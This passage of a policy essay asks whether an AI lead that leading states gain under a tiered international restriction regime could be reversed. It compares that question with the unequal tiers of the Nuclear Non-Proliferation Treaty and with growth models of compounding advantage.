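# Whether an AI lead created by a restriction regime could ever be reversed

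## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Some proposals for governing it would create a tiered restriction regime, an international arrangement that lets a few leading states develop such systems and forbids or prevents other states (the excluded states) from doing so. Supporters hope to keep dangerous systems out of places where developers might build them carelessly or fail to guard them. Critics answer that the leading states could turn AI into economic, military and surveillance power that nobody could later challenge. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found a version of this worry in them, that designs relying on a "club" of advanced states risk dividing the world into strata. A commentary from the United Nations University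 describes the same prospect for developing countries as a narrowing window.

*The Closing Window* (2026) treats a deal between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies, as a plausible route to a restraint regime. In a hypothetical version of that deal, the two powers keep the right to build frontier systems and a middle-sized ally gives it up. If, fifteen years later, the ally's government regrets having signed, what could it do?

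A government that regrets joining the agreement could leave and start its own programme, try to catch up by buying, copying and hiring, or ask the leading states for better terms. Leaving looks legally easy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval fleets, climate and the ozone layer. These mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave, and none specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty. For an AI agreement, the paper recommends a notice period of four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that signatories can stay ahead of an outsider who has started building. The government would therefore be legally free within months, and the dispute is over what it could do with that freedom.

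### The argument, step by step

Different writers supply different parts of the critics' case. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A tiered regime gives the leading states a lead in frontier AI, and the excluded states lose the right or the means to contest it.
2. The lead compounds. AI speeds up AI research, wide use brings in data and revenue, and revenue buys more computing power.
3. The lead converts into economic, military and surveillance power.
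4. Withdrawal fails, because a state that leaves regains a legal right without the capacity to use it.
5. Catch-up fails, because the leaders improve faster than followers can copy, buy or invent.
6. Renegotiation fails, because the excluded state has too little left to offer or to threaten.
7. An excluded state therefore cannot accept the regime as a provisional inequality, in the way that states without nuclear weapons could accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had a first term of 25 years according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

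*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind compounding, reconstructed from statements by people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate. In this argument, AI systems eventually do most AI research, and the supply of human experts stops limiting progress. If chips or energy become the new limit, AI helps to design and produce better chips. The pace then depends only on how good the best available systems are at research. Whoever has the best systems improves them fastest, so any gap can only grow. This conclusion assumes that followers learn little or nothing from the leader's discoveries, and much of the later disagreement is about whether that is true.

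Compounding can begin before research is fully automated. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht points to more ordinary loops that he thinks have already begun: capable models help make more capable ones, revenue pays for computing power, and users generate data that attracts more users.

Conversion takes several forms. Amadori and colleagues list military ones, including new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an opponent's ability to retaliate, and coordinated drone swarms. The economic route needs no aggression. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a country that grows faster than everyone else until it produces more than 99% of world output, without breaking any international norm. Surveillance could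 then help a dominant state stay dominant. Such a state might still collapse or change course from within, and Amadori and colleagues note that a winner's internal stability is uncertain. But they also quote Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who suggest that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, which would remove another way in which a hierarchy could end.

Renegotiation fails because of timing. A later essay from Forethought about the "middle powers", countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, warns that the longer they wait to demand guarantees, the less leverage they will have. Early promises do not easily solve this problem, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains. A promise that a state makes now has to bind it later, when it is far stronger, and a loss of money or reputation that looks forbidding today may look trivial by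 then. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem. Some advocates of an American lead plan to exploit the timing. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, would offer China and other adversaries a non-proliferation deal once an American victory was clear, when they would know that they had no alternative. The deal would include non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits, but the United States would set the terms.

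The three remedies are linked. If an excluded state could catch up after leaving, it could credibly threaten to withdraw, which would help it negotiate better terms for staying. The remedies therefore depend mostly on catch-up, but not entirely, because a state may have some other hold over the leaders. The middle-powers essay suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to sell to a rival leading state, or could insist on the ability to shut down American data centres if the United States cut off their access. A state with such a hold might renegotiate successfully without approaching the frontier.

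### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites one definition that covers every task humans can perform and another, OpenAI's, that covers most economically valuable work. The difference matters for compounding because a country whose AI does all its desk work still needs factories, mines and people to run them. Forethought argues that growth would accelerate, but it assumes that automation eventually reaches physical labour as well.

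A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, improves over time and is used across most of the economy. An excluded state that gives up the best version of one gives up much more than a weapon. How much it gives up is also a matter of degree. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, observe that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the value of AI rises continuously with its performance. Second-best AI may be worth a great deal, depending on the use. Leicht thinks that no level of performance is ever simply good enough in cyber conflict or financial trading, where one side's AI works directly against another's.

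Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its originators to others through trade, copying, theft, migration or publication. It works against compounding. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case of compounding, in which AI speeds up AI research enough that progress keeps accelerating.

A lead might eventually give its holder what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". His definition doesn't specify how long the superiority lasts. Patell and Guest use a stronger definition, which also requires that the holder can sustain its position indefinitely, and they doubt that any state could attain such an advantage. Yet they also say that America's adversaries might expect the advantage to be only temporary, which is possible under Bostrom's definition but not under theirs. This slip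 is easy to make, and it is a good reason to distinguish the size of a lead from its duration.

Sytsma introduces the term "decisive economic advantage" with an economic model of two competing blocs. It means a regime in which feedback widens an initial lead until the follower's feasible policies cannot restore balance in a relevant time. The definition sets aside large outside shocks and concerns only the leader's capacity to dominate, regardless of its intentions. Sytsma contrasts it with a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start.

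### A lag in time and a gap in power

A lag is how much later a follower reaches a capability than the leader does. A power gap is the ratio of the leader's output, military strength or other resource to the follower's. People often treat saying that a country is "a year behind" and saying that it is "half as strong" as interchangeable, but how a lag relates to a power gap depends on how fast the resource grows.

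Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path exactly one year late. If output doubles every 30 years, roughly the recent pace according to Forethought, the leader is about 2% ahead. If output doubles every year, the leader's output is twice the follower's, and if it doubles every month, the ratio is 4,096 to 1. The ratio equals 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time, so it stays constant as long as the doubling time does. This is a bounded power gap, meaning one that can be enormous but does not keep widening. A switch from slow to fast growth will widen the gap for a while, and an observer during the switch could easily mistake that for an unbounded gap.

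A widening power gap needs something more, such as growth whose rate itself keeps rising. Forethought illustrates this with a hyperbolic curve, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Let the leader start at 2 and the follower at 1, and let k be 0.01 with time in years. The leader is then twice as large at the start, three times as large after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. Throughout all this the lag never changes. The follower reaches each level of output exactly 50 years after the leader did. (The curve shoots to infinity in year 50, so it can describe only a phase of growth, and it leaves out trade and diffusion.)

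Evidence that a lag is stable does not by itself refute the critics. Leicht, for example, worries that the effects of even a permanent two-month delay in access could quickly compound. The follower need not get poorer as the gap widens. In his account, the countries on the periphery keep growing and do well by today's standards, but their influence over the countries at the centre shrinks.

The wording of a restriction affects the lag. If a treaty forbids only the current frontier, excluded states can still build older systems, and the lag stays constant. If it forbids everything above a fixed level of capability, they stop at that level while the leaders continue, and the lag grows by a year every year. The effect of a fixed limit on computing power is somewhere between these two because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms would still raise capability under the limit.

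### Lasting, costly to reverse, impossible to reverse

In this debate, "permanent" is easily confused with "lasting". A lasting lead persists for a long time, but others may still be able to end it. In an example from Forethought, a country reaches 90% of world output through better technology, but others catch up once it hits the ultimate limits of technology. The country could make its position permanent if it used its years in the lead to seize most of the solar system's energy and materials, because a share of resources does not erode as a technical lead does.

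A lead is hard to reverse if it can still be undone, but only with sacrifice. Leicht's middle powers are mostly in this position. They close their economies to foreign AI, their firms fall behind, and reopening becomes more painful with each year of delay. He calls the result a "near-permanent abdication", which leaves open the possibility of reversal.

A lead is impossible to reverse if nothing the follower could do would restore the balance. A claim that a lead is irreversible is incomplete unless it specifies whose efforts count and over what period. Twenty excluded states acting together might reverse a lead that one could not, and sixty years might be enough time where fifteen is too short. Sytsma's definition is relative in this way, since it refers to feasible policies and relevant timescales.

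Taken literally, the critics' claim that the lead "could never be challenged" means that reversing it would be impossible, but their practical conclusion requires less. A government deciding whether to sign wants to know whether it could undo the decision within a period it cares about and at a sacrifice it would accept. A reversal that costs a generation of income is not much of a remedy. But the critics have to show more than that reversal would require sacrifice, because leaving the nuclear treaty to build a bomb does too. They have to show that the sacrifice would be so much greater under an AI regime that it would change what a prudent government would sign.

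### Where the three positions part

People who think the lead becomes permanent accept every step of the argument, though careful versions attach conditions. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it or its trading bloc began with more than half of world output and made a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. Forethought doubts that a single country would make that effort, but this doubt applies less to a tiered regime, whose purpose is to block that spread. Forethought considers the most likely route to be a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

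The opposing camp expects followers to catch up, and it disagrees with the argument from the first step. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium, no input that a cartel could reliably withhold, so controls only delay followers. On this view, a lead may well bring power while it lasts, but it does not compound indefinitely, and once followers can catch up, withdrawal and renegotiation become effective again. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, although they regard the concept as ambiguous and unproven. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which technology they are discussing.

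A third group holds that the outcome depends on the terms of the restriction. Its members can accept that an unchecked lead would compound but argue that a restriction could check it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances in capability. If the halt also binds those two countries, much of the compounding stops. The "NPT+" proposal that Hatz describes keeps the tiers but tries to limit conversion through norms of use and a mechanism for sharing benefits. Finke would include conditions for relaxing the limits.

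Such terms can offer less than they appear to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement on chips that would deny the most advanced ones to states outside it. The participating states would reassess the denial once an outsider had come into compliance, but they would still decide whether to lift it. The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has an article on amendment and another on orderly withdrawal. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft also acknowledges a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that develop superintelligence, if other methods fail. A state that withdrew to build such a facility would presumably become a target.

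## How the nuclear treaty's unequal tiers could be challenged

Critics of a tiered AI regime usually grant that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is also unequal, but they argue that states without nuclear weapons had ways to contest their position, while states without frontier AI would have none. The historical record supports only part of the claim about nuclear weapons.

### Two classes in the text

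The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which five states had done.

| State | First test | Years after the United States |
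| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 16 July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 |

The treaty's cutoff date closes the upper tier to new members. A state that built its weapons later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving them up. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991.

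Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from passing nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Article II bars everyone else from receiving them, making them or seeking help in making them. Article III requires only the non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. In return, Article IV recognises a right to civil nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for it. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. One complaint, made in the Iranian outlet Tabnak's *خطر هستهای به جای انرژی هستهای!*, is that Article VI, unlike Articles I and II, has no figures or timetable.

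Members have almost no chance of rewriting these terms, and they have never amended the treaty. Under Article VIII, a third of the parties can force a conference on an amendment. To pass, the amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors. The same states must then ratify it before it takes effect for anyone. Any nuclear-weapon state or board member can therefore block an amendment, either at the vote or by refusing to ratify. Non-nuclear states on the board can use this veto to stop changes that would make the terms worse for non-nuclear states, but it doesn't help them win better terms.

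### Staying out

A state that disliked the bargain could refuse to sign. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in June 1968, four states voted against it and 21 abstained, including India, Argentina, Brazil and France, according to the IAEA's published roll call. Most of these states eventually joined, though Brazil did not do so until 1998. France and China, which qualified for the upper tier because they had tested before the treaty's cutoff date, waited until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, and Pakistan did so in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though nearly everyone believes it does.

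These three got deterrents of their own, but Article IX still excludes them from the treaty's upper tier. India's case is the most instructive because India also won back some of what it had lost. Its 1974 test led supplier countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which shut it out of most nuclear trade. In 2008 the group exempted India, so it could again buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons, a combination the treaty denies to every non-nuclear member. This took 34 years, and few other states could have waited that long or offered as much as India, which had a large market and its own scientists, and which the American government wanted as a partner in Asia.

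### Leaving

Article X lets a party withdraw without anyone's approval if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and the Security Council, and state what the events are.

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the treaty, after the IAEA demanded access to two sites that North Korea wanted to keep closed. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended the notice and kept negotiating. In the Agreed Framework of 1994, the United States promised two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. A very poor country had used the threat of withdrawal to renegotiate its terms with the strongest state in the world. The deal broke down in 2002. On 10 January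 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, reasoning that it had already served all but one day of its notice a decade earlier.

Lawyers still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Some hold that a suspended notice lapses, so North Korea had to give a new three months' notice. Others hold that a state already in breach of its safeguards cannot use Article X to escape the consequences. The other parties never ruled on this, and at their 2003 meeting the chair kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to display it. The dispute has mattered little in practice. Even if new notice was required, the three months had passed by April 2003. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal. Twenty years later, North Korea still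 has nuclear weapons and is still under sanctions.

North Korea is the only state that has withdrawn from the treaty. Withdrawing worked because it freed the country from inspections when it already had a running reactor, separated plutonium, and nearly everything else it needed to build nuclear weapons.

Iran may be the next to try. The United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026, and a memorandum signed in June has not ended the conflict. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reported that in September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had not decided whether to leave and that the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of possible withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity", according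 to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). A senior member of parliament said that it has withdrawal bills on its register and could pass them quickly once the leadership decides, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*. But TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA* reported that on 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman said no decision had reached the ministry and Iran remained a party. The three-month notice period for withdrawal has therefore not begun.

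Iran's threat to leave the treaty is taken seriously for much the same reason as North Korea's was. Iranian law allows uranium enrichment to 60%, far above what power stations normally need but short of the roughly 90% associated with weapons, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. The same stock of uranium makes the threat dangerous to carry out, because announcing an exit could bring another attack. Russia and China do not support an exit, according to Мельникова (2026), in *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. But Iranians who favor leaving can argue that membership did not protect Iran's inspected sites from attack.

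### Pressure from inside

In 1995 the treaty gave its non-nuclear members their best opportunity to challenge its unequal tiers. Article X required a conference, 25 years after the treaty entered into force, to decide by a simple majority of the parties whether it should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The five nuclear-weapon states had no veto. The conference could not have ended the treaty immediately, but it could have chosen a fixed term, after which the five would have had to seek another extension.

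On 11 May 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent, without a vote. Those that had wanted conditions got political commitments instead: a stronger review process, a list of disarmament aims that included a ban on nuclear testing by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. States finished negotiating the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. Once the extension was settled, the non-nuclear states had no comparable leverage to enforce these commitments.

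Many non-nuclear members themselves wanted the treaty to be permanent, because it binds their neighbours as well as them. A state that fears a neighbour will get the bomb may prefer lasting inequality to an open contest. The five nuclear powers therefore did not simply outmanoeuvre everyone else in 1995, and any judgement of how badly the non-nuclear members did should allow for this preference.

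Since then the main forum for complaint has been the review conference, which normally meets every five years. It works by consensus, so any member from either class can block a final document, and none can force another to do anything. The last conference to adopt a final document was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The 2015 conference failed when the United States rejected a proposal for talks on the Middle Eastern zone, and the 2022 conference failed when Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

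The 2026 conference also ended without agreement, on 22 May, after four weeks. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, did not put his eight-page draft forward, citing difficulties with several sections. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a very important difficulty was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on it. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already cut a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. The non-nuclear states had therefore lost one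 of their clearest demands on disarmament before the conference collapsed over Iran.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock in all three cases and argues that review conferences should stop focusing on such issues. That change might produce a document, but it is more doubtful that a document would lead to disarmament, given what became of the promises of 1995. Six months after the meeting, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found the parties divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

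### A rival treaty and the World Court

Frustration with the review process led a large group of non-nuclear states to write their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans both possession and use, with no exception for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. It entered into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty binds none of them, and so far none has given up a warhead because of it. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons disreputable, as earlier treaties did for chemical weapons and landmines.

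Litigation at the International Court of Justice produced a favourable opinion but no binding judgment. In a non-binding advisory opinion of July 1996, the judges found unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and conclude them, a stronger duty than the wording of Article VI suggests. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sought a binding judgment and filed claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so the other six claims did not proceed. In October 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three on the ground that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. In the British case the judges divided eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

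None of these legal and diplomatic efforts moved a state from the lower tier to the upper one or made any of the five recognized nuclear powers give up a weapon. The states that changed their position did so by building bombs, either outside the treaty or while leaving it. This was worth doing even for countries that could never match the American or Soviet arsenal, because of a peculiarity of nuclear weapons.

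### Why extra warheads stop adding power

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If the defender owns N warheads, the attack destroys a fraction d of them, and the attacker's missile defences stop a fraction m of the survivors, the attacker should expect N(1 − d)(1 − m) warheads to arrive in retaliation.

If a small power has 200 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 90% of them, and defences stop a quarter of the rest, fifteen still reach their targets. Losing fifteen large cities would probably outweigh any political aim, so the small power can deter the attack. The size of the attacker's arsenal affects the formula only through d, the share of warheads destroyed, because more warheads allow more shots at each known target. If the surviving warheads are on submarines that the attacker can't find, expanding its arsenal from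 2,000 warheads to 10,000 would be expensive and wouldn't reduce the fifteen that arrive.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper that models technology races, describes nuclear weapons as a case of sharply decreasing returns. Once a state can largely destroy its adversary even after being struck itself, it gains no direct security from being able to do so again. Earlier in the race, however, a state that has almost built a bomb has almost none of the benefit until the last breakthrough, which changes its position suddenly. The value of nuclear weapons therefore jumps with the first crude device, rises somewhat further as the state builds a force that can survive an attack, and then levels off.

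Weaker states could challenge the nuclear hierarchy because the benefit of adding warheads plateaus. The United States and Russia held nearly 86% of the 12,187 warheads that Sweden's SIPRI institute counted at the start of 2026, Tabnak reports. Britain had about 225 in SIPRI's count for the year before, yet no one supposes that Russia could attack Britain without suffering unacceptable damage. Russia's much larger arsenal can achieve little more against an opponent whose own weapons would survive an attack. A follower that arrives 19 years late, as China did, can still obtain most of what the leader has once it has built missiles and learned to hide them.

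All this depends on d staying well below 1. If sensors, some of them using AI, could find every submarine and mobile launcher, the size of an arsenal would matter again and the plateau would disappear.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For just over four years the United States was the only state with the bomb, but even this lead in a decisive technology did not turn into lasting dominance by itself. During those years the Soviet Union consolidated its hold on Eastern Europe and, from June 1948 to May 1949, blockaded West Berlin.

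Part of the explanation is that the United States had few bombs during its monopoly. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, and crews needed days to assemble one. In May 1949 an internal military study, the Harmon report, estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The attack would not by itself force a surrender, and the Red Army could still overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders also had little desire for an unprovoked war against a recent ally.

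The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the United States would have surrendered its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance and rejected it, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study of nuclear history Hatz summarises. They conclude that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. A state that still expects to catch up has good reason to reject such an offer, and the Soviet Union was three years from its first test.

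The Soviet Union built its first bomb partly through theft, copying the American plutonium design that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on. In Hatz's account, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would let the key ideas about AI leak out at a similar rate, leaving rival teams close behind. Nuclear weapons also lacked the feedback that the argument for a permanent AI lead depends on. Owning a bomb did not help anyone design a better one, and it did not earn money to pay for the next.

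The episode is weaker evidence against permanent leads than it first appears. The American stockpile reached about 170 bombs by mid-1949 and exceeded 1,000 by 1953. The CIA had judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. If it had been right, the American monopoly would have lasted eight years and ended with a force many times larger than the one the Harmon report considered. The United States might still have held back, but the monopoly lasted only four years, partly because of effective Soviet spying, and that was too short to find out. Historians have only this one case, a limitation that Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars in Hatz's review, raise about their own study of the period.

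### Who could really contest the hierarchy

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Stafford and Trager put the number of countries able to build them at about 40, of which nine have done so. On one reading, these figures support the critics' view that the inequality is provisional. About thirty states had an outside option, since they could have refused the treaty and built their own weapons, but they judged the treaty to be the better deal.

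Their choice was less free than it looks from the count alone. American pressure ended weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Others held back because an ally's nuclear weapons protected them, or because they wanted help with civil nuclear power, a motive that Stafford and Trager think mattered for Egypt and Ukraine.

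By the same figures, about 150 of the world's states never had a realistic route to the bomb. Bolivia and Chad, for example, could not challenge the treaty's hierarchy in 1968 and cannot now. Their right to withdraw has never given such states a realistic way to change their position, and critics predict the same for states excluded by an AI regime. If that alone made an agreement intolerable, most of the NPT's members should never have signed.

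They signed because the inequality did them little harm. Bolivia is no poorer for lacking warheads. Japan and Germany became two of the world's largest economies from inside the lower tier, and neither has had to take orders from Britain or France. The saturation that let some states catch up cheaply also limited what the five nuclear powers could do to the rest, since an arsenal that is good for deterrence is of little use for extracting trade concessions or running another country's affairs. The critics' contrast is stronger when restated in these terms. Most states could tolerate the nuclear hierarchy because it governed only one kind of power. The ability to overturn it explains why only a minority tolerated it.

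### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

That restatement fits the objection that AI governance researchers raise most readily against the nuclear analogy, that AI, unlike a warhead, is a general-purpose technology. The objection is usually aimed at people who want to copy nuclear institutions, but here it weakens the reassurance that states have lived with unequal tiers before. That reassurance is a much better argument for a regime that withholds bombs than for one that withholds a growing share of the economy's most useful tool.

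Stafford and Trager argue that advances in AI bring benefits long before any final milestone. These benefits diminish less steeply than the value of additional warheads, because new technology keeps opening new sources of profit and capability. There may also be tipping points at which returns rise sharply. They stress that an intelligence explosion is not guaranteed, since the returns to self-improvement may themselves diminish severely. But extra capability is worth more to a state in this kind of race than in an ordinary arms race, and the plateau that helped late nuclear powers may be missing or far away.

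Other differences between AI and nuclear weapons help the excluded states. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and private companies rather than governments do most of the work. Hatz reports a comparison of chips with uranium by Sastry and colleagues, who note that chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect and that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Unlike a spy with a stolen bomb design, who still needs plutonium, a spy who steals the weights has the model itself, although running it widely takes a lot of hardware. Baker is more hopeful about inspection and thinks the difficulty could fall to levels that nuclear inspectors have handled, provided that governments concentrate on chips and prepare early. If he is right, an agreement on AI becomes easier to enforce and harder for the excluded states to challenge.

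The treaty offers civil technology in exchange for restraint, which also raises the question of why a leader would keep its side of the bargain. Stafford and Trager model this as a game between a leader and a laggard. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the laggard's threat to start racing loses its force as the gap grows, and the leader no longer has a reason to pay. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal at the outset. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume racing, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. When the prize for winning is high, such a pact can work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

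On this account, the spread of civil nuclear skills under Article IV, which worries the NPT's defenders more than any other feature of the treaty, also helped keep the states without nuclear weapons from becoming helpless. Iran's threats carry force today in large part because it has those skills. An AI regime that gave excluded states only finished services, such as access to models running in the leaders' data centres, would share the benefits of AI without preserving any comparable threat. This result comes from a stylised model whose baseline version assumes that each side can see what the other is doing, though Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring.

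The NPT also came at a later stage of the competition than a tiered AI regime would. In Boudreaux and colleagues' reading, the treaty became possible only after the superpowers had reached mutual vulnerability and found that they both wanted to stop further spread. Hatz sets this reading beside the failure of the Baruch Plan. The leading follower had already caught up, and all five members of the upper tier had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty opened for signature. A tiered AI regime would begin while the lead is still forming, and it would help determine who leads. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a multilateral agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share some understanding of what stability between them would mean and what each would gain from restraint.

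## The case that an AI lead would become permanent

A late nuclear power could get most of what the leaders had, because extra warheads soon stop adding much. By contrast, people who expect an AI lead to become permanent think that having more AI makes it easier to get still more. Tom Davidson made the most explicit version of this argument in an August 2025 analysis for Forethought. He calls the analysis speculative and raises the main objections to it, so it is a good guide to what the argument depends on.

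### Why growth might keep accelerating

Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, but over the last 10,000 years growth in world output has sped up a great deal. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explained both facts with one mechanism. For most of history, extra output fed more people, more people produced more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Then, as families grew richer, they began to have fewer children. Extra output still funded machines and research but no longer increased the number of workers, so growth became steady.

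AGI would restore the missing link, since a country could spend its output on computers and robots that do people's work. Trammell and Korinek review the theory in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automated research would speed up the change, but they say it might not be enough by itself.

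An economy can grow faster without its growth rate continuing to rise. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses an example from the economists Korinek and Suh. A dollar of annual output requires two dollars of machinery, owners reinvest 56% of output, and a tenth of the machinery wears out each year. The economy then grows by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18% a year, and stays at that rate. A leader growing like this would never add to its proportional advantage. To do so, it would need technology to improve quickly enough that each doubling of its economy took less time than the one before. Forethought thinks this is plausible and suggests that, at the limits of technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double within weeks. It also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

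### How the larger economy pulls away

The hyperbolic curve introduced earlier, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), is about the simplest description of accelerating growth. An economy on this curve has a growth rate of k times its current output, so one twice as large grows twice as fast. The table adds outputs and growth rates to the earlier example, in which the leader starts at 2, the follower starts at 1 and k is 0.01.

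| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.33% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.67% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 1.96% | 51 |

The leader starts with two-thirds of the pair's combined output and has 98% of it in year 49. By then, the follower's output and growth rate have both nearly doubled, but the leader's have both increased fiftyfold.

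The ratio simplifies to 1 plus the lag divided by the time left before the leader's curve goes to infinity. In year 40, with a lag of 50 years and ten years left, that gives 1 + 50/10 = 6. A follower can therefore be close behind in time and still be much smaller than the leader. If it trails by seven months, it is half the leader's size when seven months are left and an eighth of the leader's size when one month is left.

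No real economy can reach infinite output, so the size of the leader's advantage depends heavily on when the acceleration stops. If it stopped seven years before the leader's output would have become infinite, a seven-month lead would make the leader's economy only about 8% larger than the follower's.

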